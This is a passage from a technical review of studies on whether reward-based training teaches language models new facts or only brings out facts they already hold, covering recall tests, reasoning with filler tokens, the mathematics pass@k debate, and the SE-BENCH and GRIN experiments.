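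A second test would use questions whose answers the model can't know, such as those about events after its training data ends. Any improvement on these has to come from better guessing or wording, and researchers could compare it with the improvement on ordinary questions. These questions would serve as a control for RL, as the random network did for Zhong and colleagues' prompts. Neither Yang and colleagues nor Ma and Hewitt report such a test.

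A third test would take the questions that the model got right only after RL and give the original model the training text where each fact probably first appeared, as Calderon and Yona did. If the original model could complete the passage, it had very probably stored the fact before RL. If it couldn't complete the passages for most of these questions, guessing would look like a much more likely explanation for the gains.

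Reading the model's reasoning is of limited help in telling recall from guessing. When asked which writer's first works formed "Plain Tales from the Hills", GPT-OSS-20B considered Rabindranath Tagore before RL and settled on "Abdul Hamid". After RL it wrote "Rudyard Kipling" at once, which looks like recall, but it gave no reasoning that could confirm this. Asked which country the Manuel M. Torres Dam is in, the trained model considered Mexico, Venezuela, Vietnam and Colombia before correctly settling on Mexico. In its reasoning it also gave the dam's fuller name and the river it stands on, so it was not simply picking a country at random.

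Ma and Hewitt say that the trained model sometimes seems "to just guess more accurately". In *Helping Language Models Reason to Remember the Knowledge They Already Have*, on their Columbia University lab's page, they place better calibration and better reasoning on a spectrum, because a model that answers immediately may have correctly recognised that it doesn't need to think. That seems right, and it blurs the boundary between recall and guessing. A model that weakly associates Ottilie Brandhorst with Lübeck has some information about her, even if it couldn't complete her biography. But a model that gives Lübeck as the birthplace of every north German botanist has no information about her in particular, and only tests like those above can distinguish the two.

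### What held-out questions can't show

Testing on held-out questions, which are kept out of training, can rule out memorised answers as another explanation for the gains only if researchers also remove facts repeated between the training and test sets. Lewis and colleagues found that about a third of the test questions in both Natural Questions and TriviaQA have a near-duplicate in the training set. A program that copied the answer to the most similar training question got 27% of Natural Questions and 29% of TriviaQA right, but it got none right when the answer hadn't appeared in training.

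Yang and colleagues' filter seems to have caught most of the duplicates. They used only about an eighth of the available Natural Questions training data. Lewis and colleagues found an average of 2.8 duplicates for each repeated test question, so a sample of that size should contain duplicates of about 10% of the test questions, and the filter removed 8.6%.

Ma and Hewitt don't describe removing duplicates. They trained on about 40,000 TriviaQA questions, roughly half of the set that Lewis and colleagues examined, so perhaps 17% of their test questions repeated a training fact. If the model missed 40% of these before RL and then learned all the ones it had missed, its score would rise by about 7 points, which is most of the 9.9-point gain by the looser measure. It probably learned far fewer, because training hadn't completed one pass through the questions and allowed only eight attempts at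 each. Still, the possible overlap makes the TriviaQA gain weaker evidence of improved recall than the 4.2-point gain on Natural Questions.

With a good filter, the gain on held-out questions can't come from memorised training answers. Yang and colleagues describe the process as "not knowledge injection, but probability redistribution". Their experiment supports this description of the test gains, but it can't show whether RL stored any of the 10,000 facts the model trained on.

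A better comparison would pair questions that the original model answered correctly equally often, then train on one question from each pair and hold out the other. Improvement on the held-out questions after RL would measure gains in general recall and guessing. Any extra improvement on the trained questions would measure what the model learned about those specific facts. Even this extra could be redistribution, since rewarding the answer "Lübeck" may strengthen a memory the model already had. To demonstrate injection, researchers would have to train the model on facts that were certainly absent from its earlier training data.

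### Evidence from inside the network

Another approach is to look for changes in how the network stores facts. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B with versions that had gone through further training. They used causal tracing, which works like this:

1. Give the model a true statement, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and record its hidden states.
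2. Give it a matching false statement, such as "The city of Seattle is in France".
3. Run the false statement again, but replace one hidden state with the corresponding one from the true statement.
4. Check whether the model is now more likely to call the statement true.

If it is, that layer and word position probably carry the relevant knowledge. Repeating this for every layer and position produces a map. For the Llama models, the maps from before and after further training correlated at about 0.98 or higher.

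This result provides little evidence about RL. Du and colleagues compared the original models with released chat models, which go through several kinds of training, and with models that had received only SFT, so none of the comparisons isolates the effect of a right-or-wrong reward. Stable locations don't rule out new facts either, because a model could store a new birthplace in the same layers as the old ones. The method also sets the lower half of each map's range to zero, which may make the maps look more alike.

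Du and colleagues also copied hidden states between the original model and the further-trained one. States from the original nearly always worked in the further-trained model, but states copied the other way often failed. They conclude that training preserves the old representations and adds new ones. This fits the view that training brings out facts the model already holds, but it doesn't rule out that the model also learns some new facts.

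Zhang and colleagues used 100 medical codes to compare the hidden states of the original Qwen2.5-32B with those of later versions. The chat version's hidden states stayed slightly closer to the original's for statements of the facts (an average similarity of 0.976) than for questions about them (0.966). They infer that further training mainly changes how models process questions. But the difference is small, and a statement already contains the answer, so a model can represent it without having stored the fact. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that comparing released models doesn't isolate the effect of RL.

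The clearest internal evidence about RL concerns mathematics. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B that other researchers had trained with spurious rewards, such as random rewards or rewards for wrong answers. The training still sharply raised its scores on some well-known problem sets. Such rewards can't teach a model which answers are correct, so the correct answers must have come from what the model already held or could work out. The original model could complete some of the problems from partial text, which suggests it had memorised them in pretraining.

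Yan and colleagues traced the effect by copying activations from the trained model into the original. They conclude that layers 18–20 trigger the memorised answer, while later layers adapt to this signal and don't store new knowledge. Strengthening or weakening particular neurons made the model rely more or less on memorised answers. So RL can bring out stored answers even when the reward is unrelated to them. The gain was only small on a problem set that the model hadn't memorised, and Yan and colleagues think it may come from better formatting.

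Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo 2 showed no such memorisation of the mathematics problems, yet both improved on factual questions in Yang and colleagues' experiment, so the same mechanism may not explain those gains. Training on factual questions with random rewards would be a simple test of how much the improvement depends on the reward being correct.

Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model through 13 stages of RL on school arithmetic. They planted errors in its intermediate steps and trained probes to detect them from its hidden states. The probes worked about equally well at every stage, scoring 0.80 to 0.84 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A probe trained to tell early stages from late ones scored 0.93 at the final answer but close to chance during the intermediate steps. RL had apparently changed how the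 model produced its answer much more than how it represented errors in the steps before it. The study covers only one small model doing arithmetic, and the change at the final answer could reflect better selection of answers or just different wording. The missing experiment for facts is to trace the same factual questions through the same model before and after RL, including some questions from the training set.

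## Does reasoning before answering reach facts that direct answers cannot?

Yang and colleagues made their models give a name straight away. Many newer models first write out their reasoning, sometimes for thousands of tokens, and developers usually train them to do this with RL. Reasoning helps with long calculations, where each step depends on the last. It also helps with questions like where Ottilie Brandhorst was born, which is more surprising because there is nothing to work out. If a model can produce some facts only after reasoning, even a large sample of direct answers will miss some of the facts its weights hold.

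### The same weights, with and without reasoning

In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested three models whose reasoning can be switched off: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the open model Qwen3-32B. The weights are the same in both modes, so switching reasoning on can't add facts to them. The researchers sampled 100 answers per question in each mode. They used 1,000 questions from SimpleQA-Verified, a corrected part of SimpleQA, and 1,000 from EntityQuestions, a set built from templates. The EntityQuestions sample covered only four kinds of fact, all with many possible answers.

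Reasoning raised pass@k above that of direct answers for all three models on both sets, and the gap often grew with k. In the most extreme cases, such as Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA-Verified, reasoning nearly doubled pass@k. The models therefore seem to hold some facts that they almost never give directly. If reasoning only made fairly likely answers more likely, direct answers should have caught up given enough samples.

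Guessing could also make the lead grow, if reasoning makes a model try more varied answers. This is a bigger concern for SimpleQA-Verified, where some answers are years, than for EntityQuestions, where a lucky guess is much less likely.

The gain from reasoning doesn't seem to come from breaking complicated questions into parts. About 90% of the SimpleQA-Verified questions need only one fact, and reasoning helped no more with the questions labelled complex than with the rest. Few questions have that label, though, so a modest difference could have gone unnoticed.

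### Thinking with no content

One explanation is that reasoning gives the model more computation. A model passes the text through a fixed number of layers to produce each token. Each extra token before the answer adds another pass, and later passes can use the intermediate results.

To test whether longer reasoning helps regardless of its content, Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. Accuracy rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% with the filler on SimpleQA-Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. Because the model might perform better just from being in its reasoning mode, the researchers also tried the sentence only once. The repeated version did better, so the extra length itself must help.

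For example, one question was when Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame. Without reasoning, Flash answered 2019. With reasoning, it correctly answered 2018, although the reasoning only restated the question and planned a web search that it couldn't run. It also answered 2018 with the long filler, but got the answer wrong with the short one. This single case could be luck, since the two years are adjacent, but it illustrates the pattern behind the averages.

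On SimpleQA-Verified, the benefit of filler grew until the filler reached about 2,000 tokens and then declined. No amount of filler matched real reasoning across the whole range of k.

For a single answer, however, filler came close to matching ordinary reasoning. Elsewhere in the paper, Flash's accuracy with ordinary reasoning is 27.9% on SimpleQA-Verified and 56.9% on EntityQuestions. If those figures cover the same questions, filler provided about three-quarters of the gain from reasoning on the first set and almost nine-tenths on the second. The content of the reasoning would then matter mostly for rarer answers, which appear only over many samples.

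### Recalling one fact to reach another

The second explanation is that the model recalls related facts, which then make the answer easier to recall. Gekhman and colleagues call this factual priming. They had another model list the facts in Flash's reasoning, leaving out any that repeated the question or gave away the answer. Flash then answered again, either with reasoning off and the list added as context, or with the list in place of its reasoning. In both cases the facts helped more than filler of similar length. On EntityQuestions, Flash did as well with the list in place of its reasoning as it did with the full reasoning.

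When asked for the tenth king of Nepal, Flash without reasoning named Jitari Malla. With reasoning, it listed the kings in order and correctly named Birendra. It also answered correctly with reasoning off when it was given the list, even without the statement that Birendra was the tenth. When it was given filler instead of the list, it named the seventh king.

This example also shows a weakness in the test. A list of the first nine kings rules out nine wrong answers, so it may help by elimination as well as by helping the model recall the answer. The filter also removed only statements that linked the answer to the question, so the answer's name could remain elsewhere in the list. In both cases the helpful material came from the model's own weights, but it is unclear whether the model used it to recall the answer or to infer it. Suppose a model first recalls that Brandhorst catalogued plants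 along the Trave, the river that runs through Lübeck. This would make "Lübeck" a more probable answer whether it helped the model retrieve a stored birthplace or only make a sensible guess.

False facts recalled during reasoning may also lead a model to wrong answers. The researchers used a version of Gemini with web search to check the facts in each piece of reasoning. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4% of answers were correct when all the recalled facts were true, compared with 26.4% when at least one was false. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Hard questions could cause both kinds of error, so the researchers also compared answers to the same question, and a smaller gap remained. This is good evidence that false recalled facts and false answers occur together, but it doesn't prove that one causes the other, because nobody inserted false facts to test this.

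Keeping only reasoning that contains facts, and only if all of them are true, would raise Flash's expected accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3% on SimpleQA-Verified and from 56.9% to 59.8% on EntityQuestions. The selection relies on web search, so it doesn't improve the model's unaided recall. Gekhman and colleagues suggest rewarding true intermediate facts during training. A reward based only on the final answer doesn't distinguish true intermediate facts from false ones. If a rollout reaches "Lübeck" through a false statement about Brandhorst's parents, it still earns the full reward, and the update makes the false statement more probable too.

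### Does thinking recover stored facts or produce new guesses?

Unlike *Thinking to Recall*, Calderon and Yona test whether the model had stored the facts, by first checking whether it can complete the Wikipedia passage that contains each one. In models trained to think before answering, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that the model had stored but couldn't recall directly, and only about 5–20% of the facts it hadn't stored.

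We would expect that difference if thinking mainly helps with recall. But the comparison is biased toward the encoded facts, because many of them had only narrowly failed the four-question test. GPT-5 could already answer the forward questions for about half of the encoded facts it failed to recall, so thinking had to fix only the reverse questions for those. A fact that the model never encoded usually starts much further from passing.

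Calderon and Yona also checked whether thinking helped only by making answers more varied. In the models trained to think, it made answers to the same question less varied, and a larger share of them were correct. This makes it less likely that the recovered facts were lucky guesses.

Thinking helped most where direct recall was weakest. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall of encoded facts by 20.1 points for rare facts and 11.3 for popular ones. GPT-5 gained 19 points on reverse questions and 12 on forward ones, which cut the gap from 9 points to 2. Even with thinking, the two models failed to recall 11–12% of all facts tested.

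### Finding a fact through its category

Some facts belong to a hierarchy that a model can reason through step by step. In one system of medical codes, 57.95 means replacing a urinary catheter. A model that can't recall this directly may still recall which chapter contains the code, then the group within that chapter, then the procedure.

Zhang and colleagues compared eight pairs of models, each an ordinary chat model and a related reasoning model. With one prompt, they asked only for the answer. With another, they told the model to work through the hierarchy first or, for PopQA, to recall related people and facts first. The table shows accuracy for one pair, the chat model DeepSeek-V3 and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

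| Questions | Prompt | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical codes | Answer only | 54.1% | 77.8% | 23.7 |
| Medical codes | Work through the hierarchy | 71.7% | 79.2% | 7.5 |
| PopQA | Answer only | 43.0% | 51.3% | 8.3 |
| PopQA | Recall related facts first | 56.9% | 56.9% | 0 |

The prompts contained no facts about the codes or people, so DeepSeek-V3 must have held more facts than its direct answers showed. The PopQA result is more convincing because the medical questions were multiple-choice, and knowledge of the right chapter alone could sometimes be enough to eliminate the other options.

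In a further test, DeepSeek-V3 and R1 had to find the nearest category shared by two patent codes, and were scored on how well they recalled the path to it. V3 scored higher on the shortest paths (0.865 against 0.725). R1 scored higher on paths of four or more steps, with a lead of 0.107 at six steps. This fits the idea that reasoning helps most on longer paths, but there were only 20 questions at each length, so the exact figures are unreliable.

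DeepSeek-R1 differs from V3 in more than its RL training, so Zhang and colleagues' own training experiment on PopQA is better evidence of what RL does than a comparison of the two models.

### The dispute over mathematics

Researchers disagree about whether RL lets a model solve problems it could not solve before, or only makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve. Most of this debate has been about mathematics.

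Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models (before RL) with their RL-trained versions on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and then overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9% ahead at 128 attempts. In a separate run, RL raised the share of training problems solved in one attempt from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

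So RL seemed to make some solutions more likely and eliminate others. Yue and colleagues also found that the trained model's solutions were about as predictable to the base model as its own most typical solutions. This suggests that RL hadn't produced a new kind of reasoning, but they tested this on only two problems.

A base model can reach a correct answer by luck, so Yue and colleagues read solutions to problems that the models rarely got right. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems from a school mathematics set, and for five of six from the AIME, a competition for strong school students.

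Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) think lucky answers are a larger problem, in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random would have about a 64% chance of getting the right answer at least once in 1,024 attempts. Wen and colleagues counted an attempt as successful only if both the answer and the reasoning were correct. An 8-billion-parameter model judged the reasoning in each solution several times.

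By this stricter measure, the RL-trained model stayed ahead of the base model on the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems up to 1,024 attempts. The 2025 result is stronger evidence because those problems appeared after the base model's training data ended. On two easier sets, the base model soon produced sound solutions too, and on Minerva, RL brought no improvement. Yue and colleagues checked solutions by hand, which is more reliable for each solution, but they covered only a few dozen problems. Wen and colleagues covered far more problems but relied on a judge that makes mistakes.

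They also explain how a reward for answers alone can improve reasoning. Let α be the chance that sound reasoning leads to a correct answer, and β the chance that flawed reasoning does. If α is greater than β, sound reasoning earns more than the group's average reward, and GRPO makes it more probable. With large groups, and with p as the current share of sound reasoning and σ as the standard deviation of the rewards, the average advantages are

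sound reasoning: (1 − p)(α − β) / σ

flawed reasoning: −p(α − β) / σ

If the model never produces sound reasoning for a problem, the reward has nothing to strengthen. The argument therefore explains how good reasoning becomes more common once it appears, but not how it first arises.

Another reply is that most experiments stopped too early. *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) trained for longer and reported new patterns of reasoning, though, as Wen and colleagues note, it also acknowledged some loss in pass@k. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) has evidence for both sides. It tested 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got right only after RL, and the base model solved every one within 64 attempts. These problems were not far beyond the base model's reach, since it averaged 23.5% on a single attempt. But when the researchers trained for another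 2,000 steps after a run had seemed to level off, accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, even by a lenient measure.

### How far RL can go from what a model already has

All these studies use models whose earlier training data is largely unknown. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) avoided this by training models with 100 million parameters from scratch on invented word problems. The pretraining problems took two to ten arithmetic operations to solve. A solution counted as correct only if every step was right, which largely excludes lucky answers.

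RL raised pass@1 but not pass@128 on problems of the length seen in pretraining, much as Yue and colleagues would predict. The result on longer problems depended on the training set. Training on problems of 11 to 14 operations, which the model could solve only occasionally, raised pass@128 by up to 42% and helped even on problems of 15 to 20 operations. RL worked best on problems just beyond what the model had learned, where the model still earned some rewards.

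A second experiment changed the setting of the stories, for example from zoos to schools, but kept the arithmetic the same. The researchers varied how many simple examples in the new setting the model had seen in pretraining. When these made up 0% or 0.1% of the data, RL failed to carry the model's skill over to the new setting. At 1% it succeeded, even on problems with 20 operations, although the pretraining examples in that setting had needed only two. RL could therefore combine familiar parts into long solutions, but only after the model had seen enough of those parts in pretraining.

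Zhang, Neubig and Yue also tried rewarding correct steps as well as correct answers, which raised pass@1 on the longer problems by 4–5%. A similar reward might reduce the false intermediate facts in factual reasoning, but it would need a grader that could check each fact, whereas in arithmetic the correct steps are known in advance.

### Combining facts without adding any

The mathematical results suggest that RL can extend what a model can do when the answer follows from information it already holds. A student who knows the axioms and the rules of proof can derive a theorem that nobody has taught them, but nobody can derive Brandhorst's birthplace from other facts.

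Some facts, however, follow from others. If a model holds Brandhorst's years of birth and death, it can work out roughly how old she was when she died, even if no text gave her age. Better reasoning could therefore let a model answer questions about facts it never read, without storing any new facts. This lies somewhere between redistribution and injection, because the answer is new but the model already held everything needed to reach it.

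Several experiments show that RL can teach this kind of combination. *Primitives and Paths* describes one in which models first learned separate functions, such as f and g, without ever seeing them combined. RL then taught them to compute f(g(x)), and this skill carried over to new settings. But in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), RL on single operations often improved those operations without reliably helping with tasks that combined them. RL on the combined tasks substantially improved performance on them and mostly preserved or improved performance on the single operations.

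A model still needs the separate skills before RL can teach it to combine them. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) first used SFT to teach models to use facts from memory and, separately, to use facts in the prompt. RL could then teach them to do both together with relatively little combined data. SFT on combined examples alone, with the same small budget of about 18,000 examples, prepared models much less well for RL.

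Experiments with invented worlds most clearly separate combining facts from knowing them. Kabra, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-Hop Reasoning*, trained small models with RL on four kinds of generated problem. In one kind, each world has 25 fictional people, and the prompt includes a short article of made-up facts about each of them. A typical task is to name the nephew of a friend of someone who likes birdwatching.

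Training on these questions nevertheless improved F1, the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one, on real questions that require combining facts from several passages. For the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, the relative gains ranged from 56% to 131%. Answer format explains little of that model's improvement, because when Kabra and colleagues rewarded only the correct format, its score on HotpotQA rose just from 0.36 to 0.38. The same reward raised another model's score from 0.02 to 0.43, so part of that model's gain from training on the fictional worlds was probably due to formatting.

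After RL, the models' written reasoning also contained more of the correct intermediate answers, although the reward depended only on the final answer. SFT on worked solutions to invented arithmetic problems raised Qwen3-0.6B's score on new problems of the same kind from 2% to 77%, compared with 65% after RL. But SFT carried over less well to HotpotQA, where the model scored 0.40, compared with 0.48 after RL.

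These results can't have come from learning useful facts, because the training contained none. They also can't show that RL improves recall, because the prompt supplied the evidence in both training and testing. On closed-book questions, the model must recall each fact from its weights as well as combine them. This may be why RL on TriviaQA, whose questions mostly require a single fact, helped much less on closed-book HotpotQA in Ma and Hewitt's experiment. The facts in HotpotQA may also be more obscure.

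A model usually has few known facts it can combine to work out an arbitrary one, such as a person's date of birth. If it knows when Brandhorst published her first paper, it might reason that she was born within a certain ten-year period, which leaves more than 3,600 possible dates. RL could make the model better at this kind of narrowing, but no amount of reasoning would single out the right day.

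## Can reward training store a fact the model has never met?

If a model can neither recall a fact nor work it out from others, it can learn the fact only if training stores it. The experiment by Yang and colleagues can't show whether RL does this, because they tested their models only on facts that were absent from the training questions. Testing it directly requires training a model on facts it lacks and then asking it about those same facts. Two groups did this in 2026, one with an invented programming library and the other with new and deliberately falsified encyclopedia articles.

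### A library with nonsense names

Yuan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *SE-BENCH*, gave random names to 268 functions from NumPy, a popular Python library for numerical calculation. For example, they renamed "mean", the function for averages, "kocito". Then they had a model rewrite the manual to match. A model that knows NumPy already knows what these functions do, so it mainly has to learn which new name goes with which function.

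The tasks are easy, since Yuan and colleagues kept only those that three strong models could all solve with ordinary NumPy. Qwen3-8B solved 85% of the single-function tasks within 64 attempts when its prompt included the relevant pages of the new manual, and none without the manual. The test tasks differ from the training tasks, but the training tasks cover every function, so a model that remembers the names should do well.

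In the relevant training runs, the model first wrote solutions with the manual in its prompt. The researchers then removed the manual and updated the model on those solutions, as if it had written them from memory. SFT trained the model to imitate the correct solutions. RL used GRPO, which scored eight solutions to each task against one another. RL usually gets stuck when the model lacks a fact, because every solution it samples is wrong. Here the model could read the manual while writing, so many of its solutions were correct and contained the right names.

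| Training of Qwen3-8B | Tasks with one function | Tasks with several functions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| SFT | 39.6% | 11.6% |
| RL | 0% | 0% |
| SFT, then RL | 54.4% | 17.9% |

Four other models, including one with 30 billion parameters and one from the Llama family, also scored zero after RL alone. After SFT, all four scored between 17% and 51% on the single-function tasks.

Zhang and colleagues got the opposite result with the same model on PopQA, where RL did far better than SFT. Their test facts were probably in the model's pretraining data but weren't among the training questions, so storing the training answers couldn't help. *SE-BENCH* instead tests the names the model trained on. The two results are consistent if SFT stores the facts in its training data, while RL improves access to facts the model already holds.

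*SE-BENCH* covers only code, and Yuan and colleagues list factual knowledge as a natural extension. But there is no obvious reason for ordinary facts to behave differently, since the link between "mean" and "kocito" is about as arbitrary as the link between Ottilie Brandhorst and Lübeck.

### Why did RL fail when it had correct answers?

To find the cause, Yuan and colleagues built a version of RL that was almost the same as SFT. It gave each correct solution an advantage of 1 and each wrong one 0, didn't clip the updates, and used a high learning rate and large batches. This version scored 51% on the single-function tasks. They then restored the usual features of RL one at a time:

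| Change to the SFT-like version | Tasks with one function |
|---|---|
| No change | 51.0% |
| Lower learning rate | 31.7% |
| Smaller batches | 31.7% |
| Clipping restored | 0% |
| GRPO's signed advantage restored | 0% |

The clipped version collected 10,560 solutions at a time and updated the model on 64 of them per step, or 165 steps per collection. With the usual clipping limit of 20%, a name's probability could reach that limit in the first few steps and gain nothing from the rest. A name that started at a probability of one in a million would need 72 successive rises of 20% to pass 50%.

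The effect of the signed advantage is harder to explain. Yuan and colleagues suspect that the penalties for below-average solutions erase new associations before they become stable, but they don't settle on a mechanism. Another possible reason is that, under GRPO's formula, the advantages in a group always sum to zero. With the manual in the prompt, most of the eight solutions probably use "kocito", including some that fail because of an unrelated mistake. The failed solutions then lower the name's probability about as much as the correct ones raise it, so the model learns what separates good solutions from bad ones but not the name they share. If all eight solutions are correct, the model learns nothing, even though it couldn't have written any of them without the manual.

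The version that scored 51% is still a form of reward training, because a test is used to select which solutions the model learns from. But the names came from the manual, and without it there would have been no correct solutions to select.

### What did RL add after SFT?

After SFT had taught Qwen3-8B some of the names, RL without the manual raised its score from 39.6% to 54.4%. Yuan and colleagues had another model classify the errors in 100 failed solutions from before this RL stage and 100 from after it.

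Before RL, 37% of the failures came from calling methods that the library's arrays don't have, such as ".tolist()". After RL, 10% did. In one task, the model had tried to add up an array with a nonexistent ".sum()" method, but after RL it used Python's built-in "sum". It had learned to avoid a risky guess, which requires no new fact about the library.

RL didn't significantly reduce the share of failures due to invented function names or misremembered parameters. Yuan and colleagues conclude that RL can't correct what SFT failed to store. That may be slightly too strong, because the failure rate on the single-function tasks fell from about 60% to 46%. An error type that kept the same share of failures would have become about a quarter less common. RL may have helped the model produce some names it had stored but rarely recalled.

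*Pushing the Limits of LLM Tool Calling via Experiential Knowledge Integration* (2026), which also trained Qwen3-8B, concludes that RL is better than SFT for "knowledge internalization" because RL better reinforces the tool-calling abilities of a model that is already strong. This conclusion concerns using and improving existing abilities, so it doesn't conflict with a score of zero on names that were new to the model.

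### Putting the correct answer into the group

If RL fails because the model never produces the missing fact, an obvious remedy is to add the correct answer to the rollouts. Hou, An and colleagues (2026), in *From Memorization to Absorption*, do this in a method called GRIN (Golden-GRPO Injection). It has three stages:

1. The model extracts simple questions and answers from a set of documents, then learns them by SFT.
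2. With each document in its prompt, the model writes a more varied set of questions and answers.
3. The model trains on this second set with a modified GRPO. For each question, it samples eight answers without the document, and the trainer adds the answer from stage 2 as a ninth.

Hou and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B on 776 documents meant to be new to it. Some were Wikipedia pages created after its training data ended, and the others covered topics on which it had failed every question in an earlier check. The test questions asked for a single fact, several facts from different places, or an inference, such as someone's age when appointed. Except in the last row, the table gives the model's accuracy when answering without the documents. Self-Tuning is an earlier method that relies on SFT with varied training material.

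| Method | Single fact | Several facts | Inference | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 11.4% | 1.0% | 0.6% | 4.3% |
| GRIN with plain GRPO in stage 3 | 5.3% | 0% | 0.2% | 1.8% |
| GRIN with SFT in stage 3 | 27.6% | 5.5% | 9.3% | 14.1% |
| Self-Tuning | 54.5% | 11.4% | 7.1% | 24.3% |
| Full GRIN | 52.5% | 21.2% | 31.7% | 35.1% |
| No training, document in the prompt | 76.5% | 34.8% | 36.6% | 49.3% |

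The untrained model's 11.4% on single facts probably comes largely from guessing, since some questions ask for things like a Canadian biologist's nationality.

Full GRIN clearly does teach the model new facts, and GRPO is part of it. But its objective treats the added answer differently from the model's own. For the added answer a*, training maximizes

A* × log π(a*)

where π(a*) is the probability that the model gives this answer and A* is the answer's reward minus the group's average. Apart from the factor A*, this is the SFT objective. It has no clipping, and the model doesn't need to have sampled the answer.

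Suppose the reward is 1 or 0, the added answer is "Lübeck", and the model gives it a probability of one in a billion. All eight rollouts are wrong, so the average reward is 1/9 and A* is 8/9. The imitation term pushes Lübeck up by about 0.89, almost as much as SFT would. Ordinary RL would push it up by only one billionth on average. If four of the eight rollouts later contain "Lübeck", A* falls to 4/9, and if all eight do, it falls to zero. The model therefore learns the fact through imitation, which weakens as more of its own rollouts are correct.

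Hou and colleagues compared this with LUFFY, which others had designed for reasoning problems. LUFFY also adds outside answers to the group, but it multiplies their effect on the update by the model's own probability for the answer divided by the probability from the model that wrote it. For a missing fact, this ratio brings back the tiny factor that makes RL so slow. LUFFY averaged 20.4% when it replaced GRIN's own objective. That is still better than the SFT version, so the effect of the outside answers can't have vanished completely, perhaps because stage 1 had already made many of them more probable.

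Self-Tuning recalls single facts about as well as full GRIN, so storing the facts doesn't seem to require RL. GRIN does better on questions that combine several facts or need an inference. As in *SE-BENCH*, adding RL seems mainly to help the model use facts it stored through imitation.

### Did every version start from the same model?

The 1.8% for plain GRPO would be a second clean demonstration that RL can't store new facts only if that version started from a model that hadn't trained on them. Hou and colleagues say that the SFT version continued from the stage 1 model, which had already trained on the facts, but they don't say this of the plain GRPO version.

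In their other experiment, on documents with false facts, the plain GRPO version answered 23% of single-fact questions with the new, false fact, up from 3% before any training. A model that had never imitated those facts would be very unlikely to discover so many of them by guessing, so the GRPO version probably also started from the stage 1 model. In that case, its 1.8% on the unseen facts would mean that GRPO destroyed much of what stage 1 had taught, which is different from being unable to learn.

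Hou and colleagues also set the KL penalty to 5, more than 100 times the value in *DeepSeekMath*. Their reward gives up to 2 points in total for format, overlap with the added answer and an exact keyword. In Li and Liu's ideal case, a reward difference of 2 with this penalty would multiply the odds of a correct answer by only about 1.5. If the plain GRPO version used the same penalty, it had little room to learn even the facts it sometimes got right. *SE-BENCH* is therefore much better evidence about plain RL. The comparison between full GRIN and the SFT version is more reliable, because both continued from stage 1.

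### Replacing a fact the model believes

Correcting an error is harder than filling a gap, because the model already gives the wrong answer a high probability. To test this, Hou and colleagues had Qwen3-4B write encyclopedia articles from memory, then had another model replace the names, dates and numbers with invented ones. One of the 252 resulting documents lists Apple on the New York Stock Exchange under the symbol APL, although the company trades on Nasdaq as AAPL. Because Qwen3-4B wrote the original articles, the invented facts contradicted its own answers, including the mistaken ones.

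After GRIN, the model gave the new fact for 55% of the single-fact questions. Hou and colleagues also sampled five answers to each question. At least one of the five contained the old belief for 90% of questions before training and 24% afterwards. If every answer had the same chance of containing the old belief, that chance would be about 5% after training. More likely, the model has almost entirely dropped some old beliefs and still often gives others.

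This test alone can't show that a model has learned the new fact, because the model can replace the old answer with some third answer. The plain GRPO version did almost as well on the test, with old beliefs surfacing for 25% of questions, but it gave the correct new fact for only 23%. The SFT version gave the new fact for 36%, while old beliefs surfaced for 40%. With Llama-3.2-3B, old beliefs surfaced about as often under GRIN (28%) as under Self-Tuning (27%). When the untrained Qwen3-4B had the document in its prompt, old beliefs surfaced for 2.5% of questions.

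### Could a reward be enough by itself?

In these experiments, the new facts came from text that people gave the model or added to its training data. In principle, the reward alone could supply a fact if the model can find it by trial and error.

Reward training can store a new fact most easily when there are few possible answers. Suppose we ask whether Ottilie Brandhorst ever married, and the model gives yes and no equal probability. A group of five rollouts will contain both answers about 94% of the time, and the average update toward the correct answer is at its largest. If we ask for her birth month and all twelve are equally likely, 40 rollouts will include the right one about 97% of the time. If we ask for the day of the year, the chance drops to about 10%.

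Some evidence suggests that reward training can store a fact that is new to the model. Reward alone trained models to reliably produce arbitrary values in bledden's small runs and an arbitrary film quotation in Clay and colleagues' experiment, but neither tested whether a model could store thousands of separate facts. Razin and colleagues' classification tasks also showed that reward training can fail even when there are few possible answers.

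There seems to be no published test with ordinary facts, but one would be easy to run. Researchers could invent 10,000 people, decide at random whether each had married, and reward a model for correct answers to yes-or-no questions about them. Accuracy well above 50% on those people would mean that the model had learned arbitrary facts from the reward, since no pretraining data could contain them. Accuracy on a second set of invented people, left out of training, should stay at 50%. Rewording the questions would check whether the model had learned more than a response to one prompt.

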